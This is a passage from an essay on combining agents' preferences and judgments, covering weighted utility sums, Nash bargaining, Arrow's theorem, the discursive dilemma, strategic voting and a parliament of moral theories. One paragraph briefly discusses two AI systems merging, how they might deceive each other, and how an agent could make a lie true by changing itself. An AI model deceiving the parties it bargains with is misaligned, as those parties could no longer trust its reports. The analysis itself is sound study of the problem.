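Another difficulty is that the scale depends on which options are included. Suppose sales gives project X a utility of 10 and project Y 8, and production gives X 0 and Y 10. If these are the only projects, each department's favourite gets 1 and the other project 0, so X and Y tie. Now add project Z, which is worth 0 to sales and 5 to production. Y is then worth 0.8 to sales, so it beats X by 1.8 to 1, although neither department would choose Z. Setting the scale with all conceivable options instead of the available ones avoids this, but then someone has to decide which options are conceivable. Peitler and Schlag concede that a planner who could change that set for each decision could justify almost anything.

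### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo tests the weighted sum with an example in which Alice and Bob want to merge into one agent that divides cake between them. Their utilities are linear, meaning that each extra slice is worth as much as the one before. If Alice has a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, and Alice gets a share s of the cake, the sum is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s, which is highest when Alice gets the whole cake. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets it all. If their weights are equal, every division is equally good, so even a small advantage, such as saving a penny on delivery, would be enough to justify giving one of them everything.

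Ngo finds all of these results unsatisfactory, but they depend on the utilities being linear. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their share. With equal weights, the sum is √s + √(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1/2, where it is about 1.41. Giving the whole cake to one person yields 1. If Alice has twice Bob's weight, she gets four fifths of the cake and he gets one fifth. Maximizing a weighted sum can therefore divide the cake between them if each member values the first slices more than later ones.

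One commenter on Ngo's proposal defends the linear case as well. If Alice's utility is linear, she should gladly trade a guaranteed cake for an even chance of slightly more than two. Suppose Alice and Bob share a bag of flour each week. Half the time, on average, it can make either three cakes of the kind Alice likes or two of the kind Bob likes, and otherwise the numbers are reversed. If they always divide the flour evenly, each gets an average of 1.25 cakes a week. An agent that weights them equally gives all the flour to whoever will get three cakes, so each gets an average of 1.5, although Bob gets none in some weeks.

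Another commenter argues that any two agents, say Alice and Bob, will become a utility maximiser if they merge in a way that leaves no Pareto improvement possible. Each policy they could adopt is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because they can choose between policies at random, the points form a convex region. If no Pareto improvement is possible, their policy lies on the region's outer edge. Some straight line touches the region there, and its slope gives the weights for which that policy has the highest weighted sum of their utilities.

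When the utilities are square roots, the edge is a quarter of a circle, and each point on it has its own weights. When they are linear, the edge is a straight line and equal weights fit every point on it, so maximizing the sum doesn't determine which point Alice and Bob should pick. They can reach any point on the line by tossing a biased coin to decide whether to become an agent that serves Alice or one that serves Bob. The commenter expects the edge to be curved for real agents, which would make the coin unnecessary.

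Ngo replies that these solutions fail when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Usually the only way to find out what Alice wants is to ask her, and she can gain by exaggerating. If they toss a coin and Bob loses, he has nothing to gain from keeping his word. Outsiders can interfere too. One of Alice's friends might offer the merged agent cheap flour on the condition that Alice eats the cakes, and an agent that weights Alice and Bob equally would then spend Bob's resources on her as well.

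A commenter suggests that two AI systems could avoid deception by building a successor together, with each checking the successor's code before they hand over their resources. Ngo thinks this helps only if their goals are written explicitly in the code, unlike in a neural network that nobody can interpret. An agent could also make a lie true by changing itself, for example by becoming furious without cake after falsely claiming that it would be.

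These replies weaken the prediction that real parts will merge in this way, but they don't refute the theorem, which describes what the merged agent would be like, not how anyone would create it. Ngo compares the problem to a marriage. It might be most efficient for one spouse to make every decision with both people's interests in mind, but the other would have to trust that spouse to keep doing so. He thinks countries accept the inefficiencies of democratic competition for the same reason. For such cases he prefers procedures that leave each member some control, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose.

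### Fairness and the independence axiom

If Alice and Bob can't cut the cake, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them, because the toss gives both a chance. But on Harsanyi's premises, a group that is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob must consider the toss equally good. An expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, since one of them is always at least as good as the toss. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

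The conflict comes from the independence axiom, which is part of Harsanyi's second premise. If the group prefers the toss to giving Alice the cake, independence implies that it prefers Bob getting the cake to Alice getting it, since the toss only moves half of Alice's chance to Bob. By the same reasoning, if the group also prefers the toss to giving Bob the cake, it must prefer Alice getting the cake to Bob getting it, which contradicts the first preference.

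A defender of the axiom can point out that a group with Diamond's preference may never hand over the cake. If the coin lands in Alice's favour, the group has to choose between giving her the cake and tossing again, and it prefers to toss again. The group could avoid this without violating independence by treating "Alice gets the cake after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Alice gets the cake without one" and valuing the first more highly. But under Harsanyi's theorem the group can value only what its members value. If Alice and Bob care only about cake, the weighted sum of their utilities is the same for both outcomes.

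Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom instead. He thinks rational agents should be able to carry out earlier commitments about how to decide, and even commitments they never made but would have made if asked. If Alice and Bob agreed to settle it with one toss, their group gives Alice the cake because she won, even if it would otherwise prefer another toss. This is a form of resolute choice, so it too relies on people keeping to a plan they no longer like.

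### Multiplying the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose a bargain that produces the even split Ngo was looking for. Let dA and dB be the utilities that Alice and Bob would get if they failed to agree. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

(uA − dA) × (uB − dB)

If they get nothing without an agreement and both have linear utilities, the product is s(1 − s), which is highest when each gets half. Here is how this compares with adding the utilities with equal weights, when each person's utility for the whole cake is 1:

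| Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Highest sum | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Any division | Half each |
| Square root | Square root | Half each | Half each |
| Linear | Square root | 3/4 to Alice, 1/4 to Bob | 2/3 to Alice, 1/3 to Bob |

The product also avoids the problem of comparing members' utilities. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the same agreement still has the largest product. The result depends on what each person could get alone instead of on weights. If Alice could get 0.4 of a cake without Bob, and Bob could get nothing without her, the product for two linear utilities would be (s − 0.4)(1 − s), where s is Alice's share, and her share would rise to 0.7. Alice therefore has a reason to exaggerate what she could get alone.

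Garrabrant's *geometric rationality* builds on the same idea, using geometric means where Harsanyi would use ordinary averages. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so maximising it gives the same result as Nash's rule. If one member gains nothing, the geometric mean is zero however much the others gain, so the group has a strong reason to give everyone something. Members can have different weights, which appear as exponents. With linear utilities and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the group maximises s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4 and gives Alice 60 per cent of the cake, whereas the weighted sum gave her all of it.

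Peitler and Schlag prove that an expected utility maximiser can't follow Nash's rule. If the cake can't be cut, giving it to either person yields a product of 1 × 0 = 0. A coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. The rule ranks the toss above both of its results, as Diamond thought a fair group should. Peitler and Schlag count this against the rule and recommend adding utilities scaled from 0 to 1 instead, though someone who agrees with Diamond would count it in the rule's favour.

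In a single decision, the two approaches can be hard to tell apart. Under Nash's agreement, neither member can gain without the other losing, so the agreement also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. In the last row of the table, the weights are about 1.50 for Alice and 1.73 for Bob, while in the row above they are equal. An observer who saw only one division could describe the pair as a single agent adding up utilities, but one who saw several would find that no fixed weights explained them all.

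### When the members disagree about the facts

So far the members have agreed about probabilities, as Harsanyi's third premise requires. If they disagree, they can support the same choice for opposite reasons. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses an example from 2004 in which two men agree to a duel because each expects to win. Suppose each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and is 90 per cent sure that he will win. For each man, the expected utility of fighting is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so both prefer to fight.

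Both men prefer the duel, so if the pair respects unanimity, it must prefer the duel too. But whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5. With equal weights, the total is −4 whatever probability the pair assigns to each result. Even if the pair adopted the first man's belief that he will probably win, it would approve of the duel only if his utility had more than about 92 per cent of the weight.

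Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, proved that this problem is general. Suppose the members differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, and the group has a single probability distribution and a single utility function. The group can then respect every unanimous preference only if one member is a dictator whose beliefs and utilities it adopts. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that a similar impossibility remains even if the group's preferences can take more flexible forms. Letting the group hold several probability distributions at once doesn't solve the problem either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second condition, that the group never ranks one option at least as high as another unless some member does. The group can meet both conditions only if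 all the members share one probability distribution.

Many economists call the two men's agreement *spurious unanimity* and conclude that it shouldn't count, because at least one of them must be wrong about his chances. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) requires the group to respect unanimity only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then average their beliefs, and separately add up their utilities after scaling them to the same range. Here, the group would estimate that each man has an even chance of winning, and would call off the duel.

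Mongin and Marcus Pivato have pointed out that agreeing on the probabilities isn't always enough. Suppose a project will fail only if two suppliers both close, and each supplier has an even chance of closing. Alice has learned that the first has closed and Bob that the second has, but neither has told the other. Each gives the project a 50 per cent chance, so they seem to agree, although together they know that it will fail. Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*. Sharing what they know would solve the problem here, but it wouldn't help members who draw different conclusions from the same information.

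### Shifting weight to the better predictor

A group can keep unanimity if it gives up having a single set of beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what policy two people with different goals and beliefs should give a machine that will act for them both. He assumes that they want a policy that is Pareto efficient when each person judges it by their own beliefs.

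In his example, a robot will give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or split it equally between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The cake will turn out to be red or green. Neither person cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

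No fixed weights produce it. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, the sum is highest when Bob gets the whole cake. If she has between one and two thirds, it is highest when they share, and if she has more than two thirds, it is highest when she gets the whole cake. The colour makes no difference in these cases. At exactly one third, giving Bob the cake ties with sharing it, so the robot could let the colour break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half. Critch and Russell (2017) use this example in *Servant of Many Masters* to show that the usual weighted sum fails when beliefs differ.

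The efficient policy still maximises a weighted sum when Alice and Bob first choose it, but each person's expected utility uses that person's own probabilities:

wA × (utility Alice expects) + wB × (utility Bob expects)

Alice's expected utility is the sum, over everything the robot might observe, of the probability she gives to that observation times the utility she would expect after it. The robot can therefore plan for each observation separately. After observing something, it should multiply each person's starting weight by the probability they had given to that observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave rain 90 per cent while Bob gave it 10 per cent, their weights after rain are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. A second day of rain, with the same forecasts, would make the ratio 81 to 1. If the first day is dry instead, the ratio is 1 to 9. When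 the two people have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

The arithmetic is the same as for a single agent learning from evidence. Such an agent might start out thinking Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right about everything, both how the world works and what is worth wanting. Rain would then make it more confident in both Alice's forecasts and her goals. Critch suggests this might be why some people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions, though he treats the link between facts and values as a fiction that makes the mathematics easier.

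The shift works like a bet between Alice and Bob, with influence over the robot as the stake. The weights apply to all the robot's later decisions, so whoever forecasts the weather badly can also lose influence over what to have for dinner. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if both parties remain willing to honour it once the bets are settled. Critch also lists problems that efficiency doesn't solve. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be efficient, and either of them may misreport their beliefs, their goals or what they could get without a deal.

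The cake policy also resembles the duel. Only one of Alice and Bob gets the cake, so their utilities add up to 30 whatever its colour, while sharing always gives a total of 40. A bystander who thought the two colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15, less than the 20 they would each get from half the cake. Critch answers that his result applies only after Alice and Bob have heard each other's views and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob knew something she didn't, she would first change her own forecast or offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information. This answer deals with disagreements caused by not sharing information. But if they still disagree afterwards, someone who thinks the pair should call off the duel has the same reason to make them share the cake.

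## Voting on preferences and judgments

Adding up utilities requires knowing how strongly each member feels, but a group often has much less information. Voters might only rank the candidates, and a judge might only answer yes or no.

### Majority cycles

Suppose three directors have to choose a city for their company's new warehouse. They rank the options like this:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
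|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Antwerp | Bremen | Cork |
| Production | Bremen | Cork | Antwerp |
| Finance | Cork | Antwerp | Bremen |

Sales and finance prefer Antwerp to Bremen, so Antwerp beats Bremen in a majority vote. Sales and production prefer Bremen to Cork, and production and finance prefer Cork to Antwerp. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each director's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such *majority cycles* in the eighteenth century.

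Whichever city the company chooses, a majority of the directors would prefer another city. If the directors hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining city, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result. Cork wins if the first vote is between Antwerp and Bremen, Antwerp wins if it is between Bremen and Cork, and Bremen wins if it is between Cork and Antwerp.

### Arrow's theorem

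Condorcet and his successors took particular voting procedures and studied their properties. The economist Kenneth Arrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, started from the properties people might want and asked which procedures have them. He proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options and a finite number of members, no procedure for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

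- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure gives a result whatever the members' rankings are.
- **Social ordering.** The result ranks all the options, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks A against B depends only on how each member ranks A against B. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for gambles.)
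- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no member whose preferences the group always adopts.

The proof is about *decisive* sets of members. A set is decisive if the group adopts its members' preference whenever they all agree. The weak Pareto condition makes the set of all members decisive. The main step is to show that any decisive set of two or more members contains a smaller decisive set.

Suppose sales and production are decisive together, and the rankings are those in the table. Both prefer Bremen to Cork, so the company does too. The company also has to rank Antwerp against Cork. If it puts Antwerp higher, it sides with sales alone, because the other two directors prefer Cork. Otherwise, it ranks Cork at least as high as Antwerp. Since it ranks Bremen above Cork, it must then rank Bremen above Antwerp. In that case it sides with production alone, because the other two directors prefer Antwerp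 to Bremen.

A director who can prevail alone on one pair of cities can prevail on every pair. Suppose the company ranks Antwerp above Cork because sales does, though the other two directors disagree. By independence, it must do so whenever the directors divide in the same way over those two cities, wherever they rank Bremen. Now suppose sales ranks Antwerp first, Cork second and Bremen last, while the other two rank Cork first. The company puts Antwerp above Cork because sales does, and Cork above Bremen because everyone does, so it must put Antwerp above Bremen. This holds however the other two rank Antwerp against Bremen and, by independence, wherever anyone ranks Cork. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that sales is a dictator. In a larger group, the main step of the proof takes a decisive set, whose members prevail whenever they agree, and narrows it until only one person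 is left.

Any rule the company uses will violate at least one condition. Letting the finance director always decide violates non-dictatorship. Always ranking cities alphabetically violates weak Pareto, because it puts Antwerp above Bremen even when everyone prefers Bremen. A veto committee doesn't always produce a complete ranking. With the rankings in the table, it couldn't rank any two of the cities, because some director would object to putting either one above the other.

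A group can also give up unrestricted domain, because majority voting works well if the members' rankings are similar enough. Suppose the directors are choosing between a small, a medium and a large warehouse, and each prefers sizes closer to their own ideal size. Then nobody ranks medium last. The economist Duncan Black showed that with preferences like these and an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. In the table, by contrast, each city comes last for one director.

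The Borda count also avoids Arrow's result, but it gives up independence. It gives each option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. Three directors rank Antwerp first, Bremen second and Cork third, and two rank Bremen first, Cork second and Antwerp third. Bremen wins with 7 points to Antwerp's 6. If those two directors decide that Cork is worse than Antwerp, Antwerp gets 8 points and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about Antwerp and Bremen. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids Arrow's result by using the strength of the members' preferences, which rankings don't record.

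### Criteria that vote inside one person

Arrow's theorem also applies to a single person who ranks options from several points of view. The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it this way in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. If a person combines the rankings from these points of view in a way that meets Arrow's other conditions, one point of view must be a dictator. For example, a shopper who always buys the cheapest product, and considers quality only when prices are equal, chooses consistently because price is the dictator.

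Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* describes someone who compares three universities by research, teaching and influence outside academia. If the rankings on these criteria differ in the same way as the three directors' rankings of the cities, and she prefers whichever of two universities is better on most criteria, her preferences are circular.

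In *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, Elster writes that we more or less know what rationality means for individual choices, but that its meaning for policy choices is less clear. Gregory Kavka questioned this contrast in a 1991 article, arguing that a person with several criteria can face the same difficulties as a group. She can avoid them if she can weigh her criteria against each other, for example by deciding how much research makes up for a given loss in teaching, but being one person doesn't help her if she can't make such comparisons.

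May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested whether people's preferences really form such cycles. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

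X is better than Y on two of the three criteria, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. To hide this pattern, May presented the pairs at different times and labelled the partners with random letters. Seventeen students preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, matching the majority of criteria for each pair, and none had the opposite cycle. Of the others, 21 ranked the partners X, Y, Z, and 24 had some other consistent ranking. The students' majority preferences also formed a cycle, with X preferred to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29.

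Chance could also explain why all 17 cycles went the same way. If every student had chosen at random, with a 39 in 62 chance of picking X over Y and similar chances for the other pairs, about 19 of them would have produced the cycle that May found and about one the opposite cycle. Because each student chose only once from each pair, the counts don't show whether the students had lasting circular preferences or wavering ones.

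Asking the same people repeatedly is a better test. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series of five. The first paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less but was slightly more likely to pay, up to $4.00 with probability 11/24. Many participants preferred the larger prize when choosing between neighboring gambles, because the probabilities looked almost the same, but preferred the gamble more likely to pay when choosing between the first and the last.

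Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a different source of cycles and found that a circular pattern could be the most common one. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, another pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, but the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. These experiments show that simple comparisons between options can produce cycles, but not that the criteria behind the choices are agents.

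When criteria conflict, even a choice between two options can depend on how the voter adds up the same judgments. In another of Nurmi's examples, a voter compares two candidates on three issues by five criteria. Three of the criteria each favour the first candidate on two issues and the second candidate on the remaining one, which is a different issue each time. The other two criteria favour the second candidate on every issue. The first candidate wins by three to two if the voter counts the criteria on which each candidate wins most issues, but the second candidate wins all three issues if the voter counts the criteria separately for each issue.

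### The discursive dilemma

Courts with several judges face this problem in practice. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. The three judges answer like this:

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
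|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the *discursive dilemma* because it can arise in any group that discusses connected questions.

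In a *premise-based* procedure, the judges vote on the contract and on the breach, and the law then settles liability. In a *conclusion-based* procedure, each judge reasons alone and the court counts only the votes on liability. In a *sequential* procedure, the judges vote on one question after another, but an earlier answer stands if it already settles a later question. The same votes lead to different results:

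| Procedure | Contract | Breach | Liable | Majority view that the court overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not liable |
| Conclusion-based | No finding | No finding | No | None |
| Sequential: liability, contract, breach | Yes | No | No | There was a breach |
| Sequential: liability, breach, contract | No | Yes | No | There was a contract |

The conclusion-based procedure overrules nobody, but the court can't give reasons for its verdict. The sequential procedure always gives consistent answers, but they depend on the order of the questions. If the court considers liability last, the result matches that of the premise-based procedure.

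Many groups decide sequentially without having planned to. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Even if a majority of members opposes such cuts, the party has to accept them, revise an earlier promise, or make promises that don't fit together.

The premise-based procedure can even overrule everyone. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each claim has a two-to-one majority, so the procedure approves it. That result is hard to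 justify to workers who are spending their own money. Overruling everyone may be easier to defend in a court, whose judges owe the parties a reasoned decision.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that work for every possible set of consistent individual judgments and meet two further conditions. *Anonymity* means it doesn't matter who holds which view. *Systematicity* means the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If the group has to judge two unconnected propositions and whether both are true, no such procedure always gives it a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything those judgments imply.

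The case of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two that the defendant broke it, and two that the defendant isn't liable, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. It can't accept all three without contradicting itself. If it accepts none, it must hold that the defendant is liable, because its judgments have to be complete. But liability implies that there was a contract, which the court has rejected. The proof also applies to any rule that requires a special majority.

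The theorem resembles Arrow's. List and Pettit (2004) compare the two in a companion paper and conclude that they are related, but that neither follows trivially from the other.

The ways to avoid these problems are similar too. A group can appoint a chair to settle contradictions, which gives up anonymity. It can also treat some questions as premises, which gives up systematicity and requires the members to agree on which questions are premises. But a member who is more confident that the defendant isn't liable than that there was no breach may want to reason from the verdict back to the facts.

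A group can also avoid contradictions by leaving a question open unless more than two thirds of the members agree on the answer. This works for three questions because fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted answer, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member is consistent. But a court of three would have to be unanimous to answer any question, so it would decide nothing with the votes in the table.

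Finally, the members may agree enough to avoid the problem. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proves that majority voting is consistent if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The member in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group adopts that member's judgments. The three judges can't stand in such a line. The first two questions require Judge 3 to stand in the middle, but on liability she would then be the only one who says yes, between the two who say no.

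### Whether a group can have a view of its own

List and Pettit use these results to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, and they develop the argument further in their book *Group Agency* (2011). A group that pursues a purpose needs consistent judgments, because contradictory ones can't guide its actions. It may also have to justify itself, as a promotions committee does to a candidate or a company to its shareholders. But the theorem implies that such a group can't always settle each question by counting its members' judgments on it. To stay consistent, the group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and the three workers' company may hold one that all three reject.

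This doesn't mean that the group has a mind separate from its members. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges' answers to all the questions fully determine the court's decision, though it can't be worked out from their answers about liability alone. Suppose Judges 1 and 2 had both denied that there was a contract and accepted that there would have been a breach. The votes on liability would still be no, no and yes, but the court would now find the defendant not liable.

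One objection is that a group doesn't need consistent views. The economist James Buchanan, whose complaint Levi (1982) discusses, thought that Arrow was demanding from voting a kind of rationality that belongs only to individuals. On this view, people use votes and markets to pursue their separate aims, so a majority cycle shows only that they disagree. Nida-Rümelin similarly uses the paradoxes of voting in *Zur Philosophie der Demokratie* (1991) to argue against seeing a democracy as a collective actor that represents its citizens' combined interests.

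List and Pettit can accept this for groups that never have to act on a connected set of judgments, such as shoppers in a mall, who have no obligation to agree on a common policy. But a court or a governing party has to act on its earlier decisions, and it usually has procedures for keeping its decisions consistent.

For an observer who knows all the judges' votes and the court's rules, the sceptic is right that ascribing beliefs to the court adds nothing, because the observer can already work out the verdict. But a lawyer who knows only that the court has found a contract and a breach can also predict the verdict, by treating the court as holding those two views and drawing the conclusion that follows. She would predict wrongly if she knew only that most of the judges thought the defendant wasn't liable. This is a good reason to describe the court as an agent, provided that the judges follow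 the procedure. If they abandon it whenever they dislike the outcome, she could predict the verdict better from their own goals.

### Strategic voting

A judge can change the outcome within the rules by voting against her own beliefs. Suppose Judge 1 cares only that the defendant goes free. Under the premise-based procedure, she can vote that there was no contract, although she believes there was one. Only Judge 3 then votes that there was a contract, so the defendant isn't liable. The conclusion-based procedure gives her no reason to lie, because her honest vote is already against liability.

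The directors can do the same. Suppose they vote on Antwerp against Bremen first, and then on the winner against Cork. If everyone votes honestly, Antwerp wins the first vote and Cork wins the second, which is the worst result for sales. If sales instead votes for Bremen over its favourite, Antwerp, in the first round, Bremen wins both votes and sales gets its second choice.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this problem is general. Suppose a voting rule picks a single winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and no voter is a dictator. Then in some situations a voter does better by misreporting their preferences, so no rule of this kind is incentive-compatible. With only two options, majority voting is incentive-compatible, because voting for the option one likes less can only help that option win.

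*Random ballot* avoids the theorem by using chance. Each voter names one option, and someone draws a single ballot at random to decide the winner, so each option wins with probability equal to its share of the votes. A ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then the option it names wins, so voters do best by naming their favourite. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three options, random ballots are the only rules that are immune to strategic voting and never pick an option that everybody likes less than another. These include versions in which some voters' ballots are more likely to be drawn than others.

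Random ballot also avoids Arrow's theorem, because it produces a lottery instead of a ranking. A court using random ballot would have to draw one judge to answer all the questions, because drawing a different judge for each question could bring back the contradiction.

A drawback of random ballot is that it takes no account of compromises. Suppose three friends each have a favourite restaurant that is worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and a fourth restaurant is worth 0.9 to everyone. If each friend votes for their favourite, each has an expected value of only 1/3. They would all do better by agreeing to vote for the fourth restaurant.

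### A parliament of moral theories

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply this incentive to compromise to the question of how a single person should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is right. Developing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they suggest that she imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates can bargain, exchange votes and propose new options before they vote. They believe that the result will be decided by a random ballot, which Newberry and Ord call *proportional chances voting*.

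In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40 per cent probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to the view that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed the most probable theory, she would choose the pie. If she instead picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would choose the linguine, which is allowed by two theories with a combined probability of 50 per cent.

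Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, since nobody strongly objects to it. The delegates for human welfare only mildly prefer the pie, while all the others strongly object to it and have reason to offer them something in return for giving it up. The delegates for all animals have a similar reason to bargain against the linguine.

The lottery makes even a majority willing to bargain. Suppose one theory has 60 delegates and another has 40, and they value the options like this:

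| Option | Value to the 60 delegates | Value to the 40 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8 |

In an ordinary majority vote, the 60 would choose A. With proportional chances, if each side votes for its favourite, the 60 expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the 40 expect 4. Both sides do better by voting for C. To remove the risk that an option with very few votes wins by chance, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would follow, and then let the option with the most votes win. Real politicians would eventually notice this deception, but the delegates are imaginary and know only what Kira decides they know.

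A theory doesn't gain power in this parliament just because the stakes are extreme according to that theory. If Kira instead maximised the sum of the theories' values, weighted by their probabilities, a very unlikely theory on which killing an insect is murder could dominate her decisions. With the parliament, she also doesn't have to compare one theory's values with another's.

The parliament inherits the problems of voting. Newberry and Ord show that three equally likely theories can produce a majority cycle when the parliament considers two options at a time. Making decisions separately can also lead to a dominated strategy. Suppose the 60 delegates value winning the first decision at 1 and the second at 10, and the 40 delegates value them the other way round. If each decision goes to a separate lottery, the 60 expect 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 and the 40 expect 4.4. If each side gave way on the decision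 it cared less about, both would get 10. The delegates can make this exchange only if they consider the decisions together. Considering all of Kira's future decisions at once would solve the problem completely, but no one could work out what the parliament would choose.

A person deciding how to spend money can sometimes divide it instead of voting. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant consider splitting donations between charities in proportion to the probability of the theories that recommend each charity. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

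Bargaining also makes the parliament vulnerable to threats, a weakness that Newberry and Ord don't discuss. Suppose a fourth option, D, is worth −20 to the 60 delegates and 9 to the 40. The 40 announce that they will vote for D unless everyone votes for B, their favourite. If the 60 refuse and vote for A, they expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If they give in, they get 0. So if they believe the threat, they should vote for B.

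The 40 delegates would lose very little by carrying out the threat, because they would expect 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 instead of the 4 they would get by voting for B. The 60 might respond by committing never to give in, or by making a threat of their own, and the result would then depend on who could commit first. Requiring all delegates to vote for their favourite option would rule out such threats, but it would also prevent the delegates from agreeing on C.

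## Describing agents and their parts in the same terms

The delegates in Kira's parliament have goals and bargain over them, but the parliament produces only a choice of dinner. Theories of voting generally work the same way, taking agents as input and producing a ranking, a verdict or a lottery. Such a theory can describe how three departments make a decision for their company. But if the company then joins a trade association with forty others, someone has to add a way to get from that decision to a member with beliefs and goals.

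Kulveit wants a theory that doesn't need this extra step. He has three requirements for it:

1. It represents parts and wholes with the same type of mathematical object at every level, which makes it *scale-free*.
2. It is expressive enough for real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.
3. Its objects are agents, so they represent something like beliefs and goals.

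In his example of a theory that isn't scale-free, agents vote and the result is a contract, which is a different type of thing from the people who sign it. David and John's pizza contract fixes how often each of them gives up his veto, but it has no preferences, so it can't negotiate a second contract with the couple next door. It also can't want anything from David or John, whereas a company can want its employees to be more loyal.

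Harsanyi's theorem does better, because the members and the group are all expected utility maximisers, and a group can be a member of a larger group. But the group's utility is only a weighted sum of its members' utilities, so the theorem cannot describe a group that cares about something none of its members cares about, or that tries to change what they want.

Kulveit compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and board-game players each understood part of the problem and few people expected mathematics to help. He hopes to eventually have a theory that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

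### Cartesian frames

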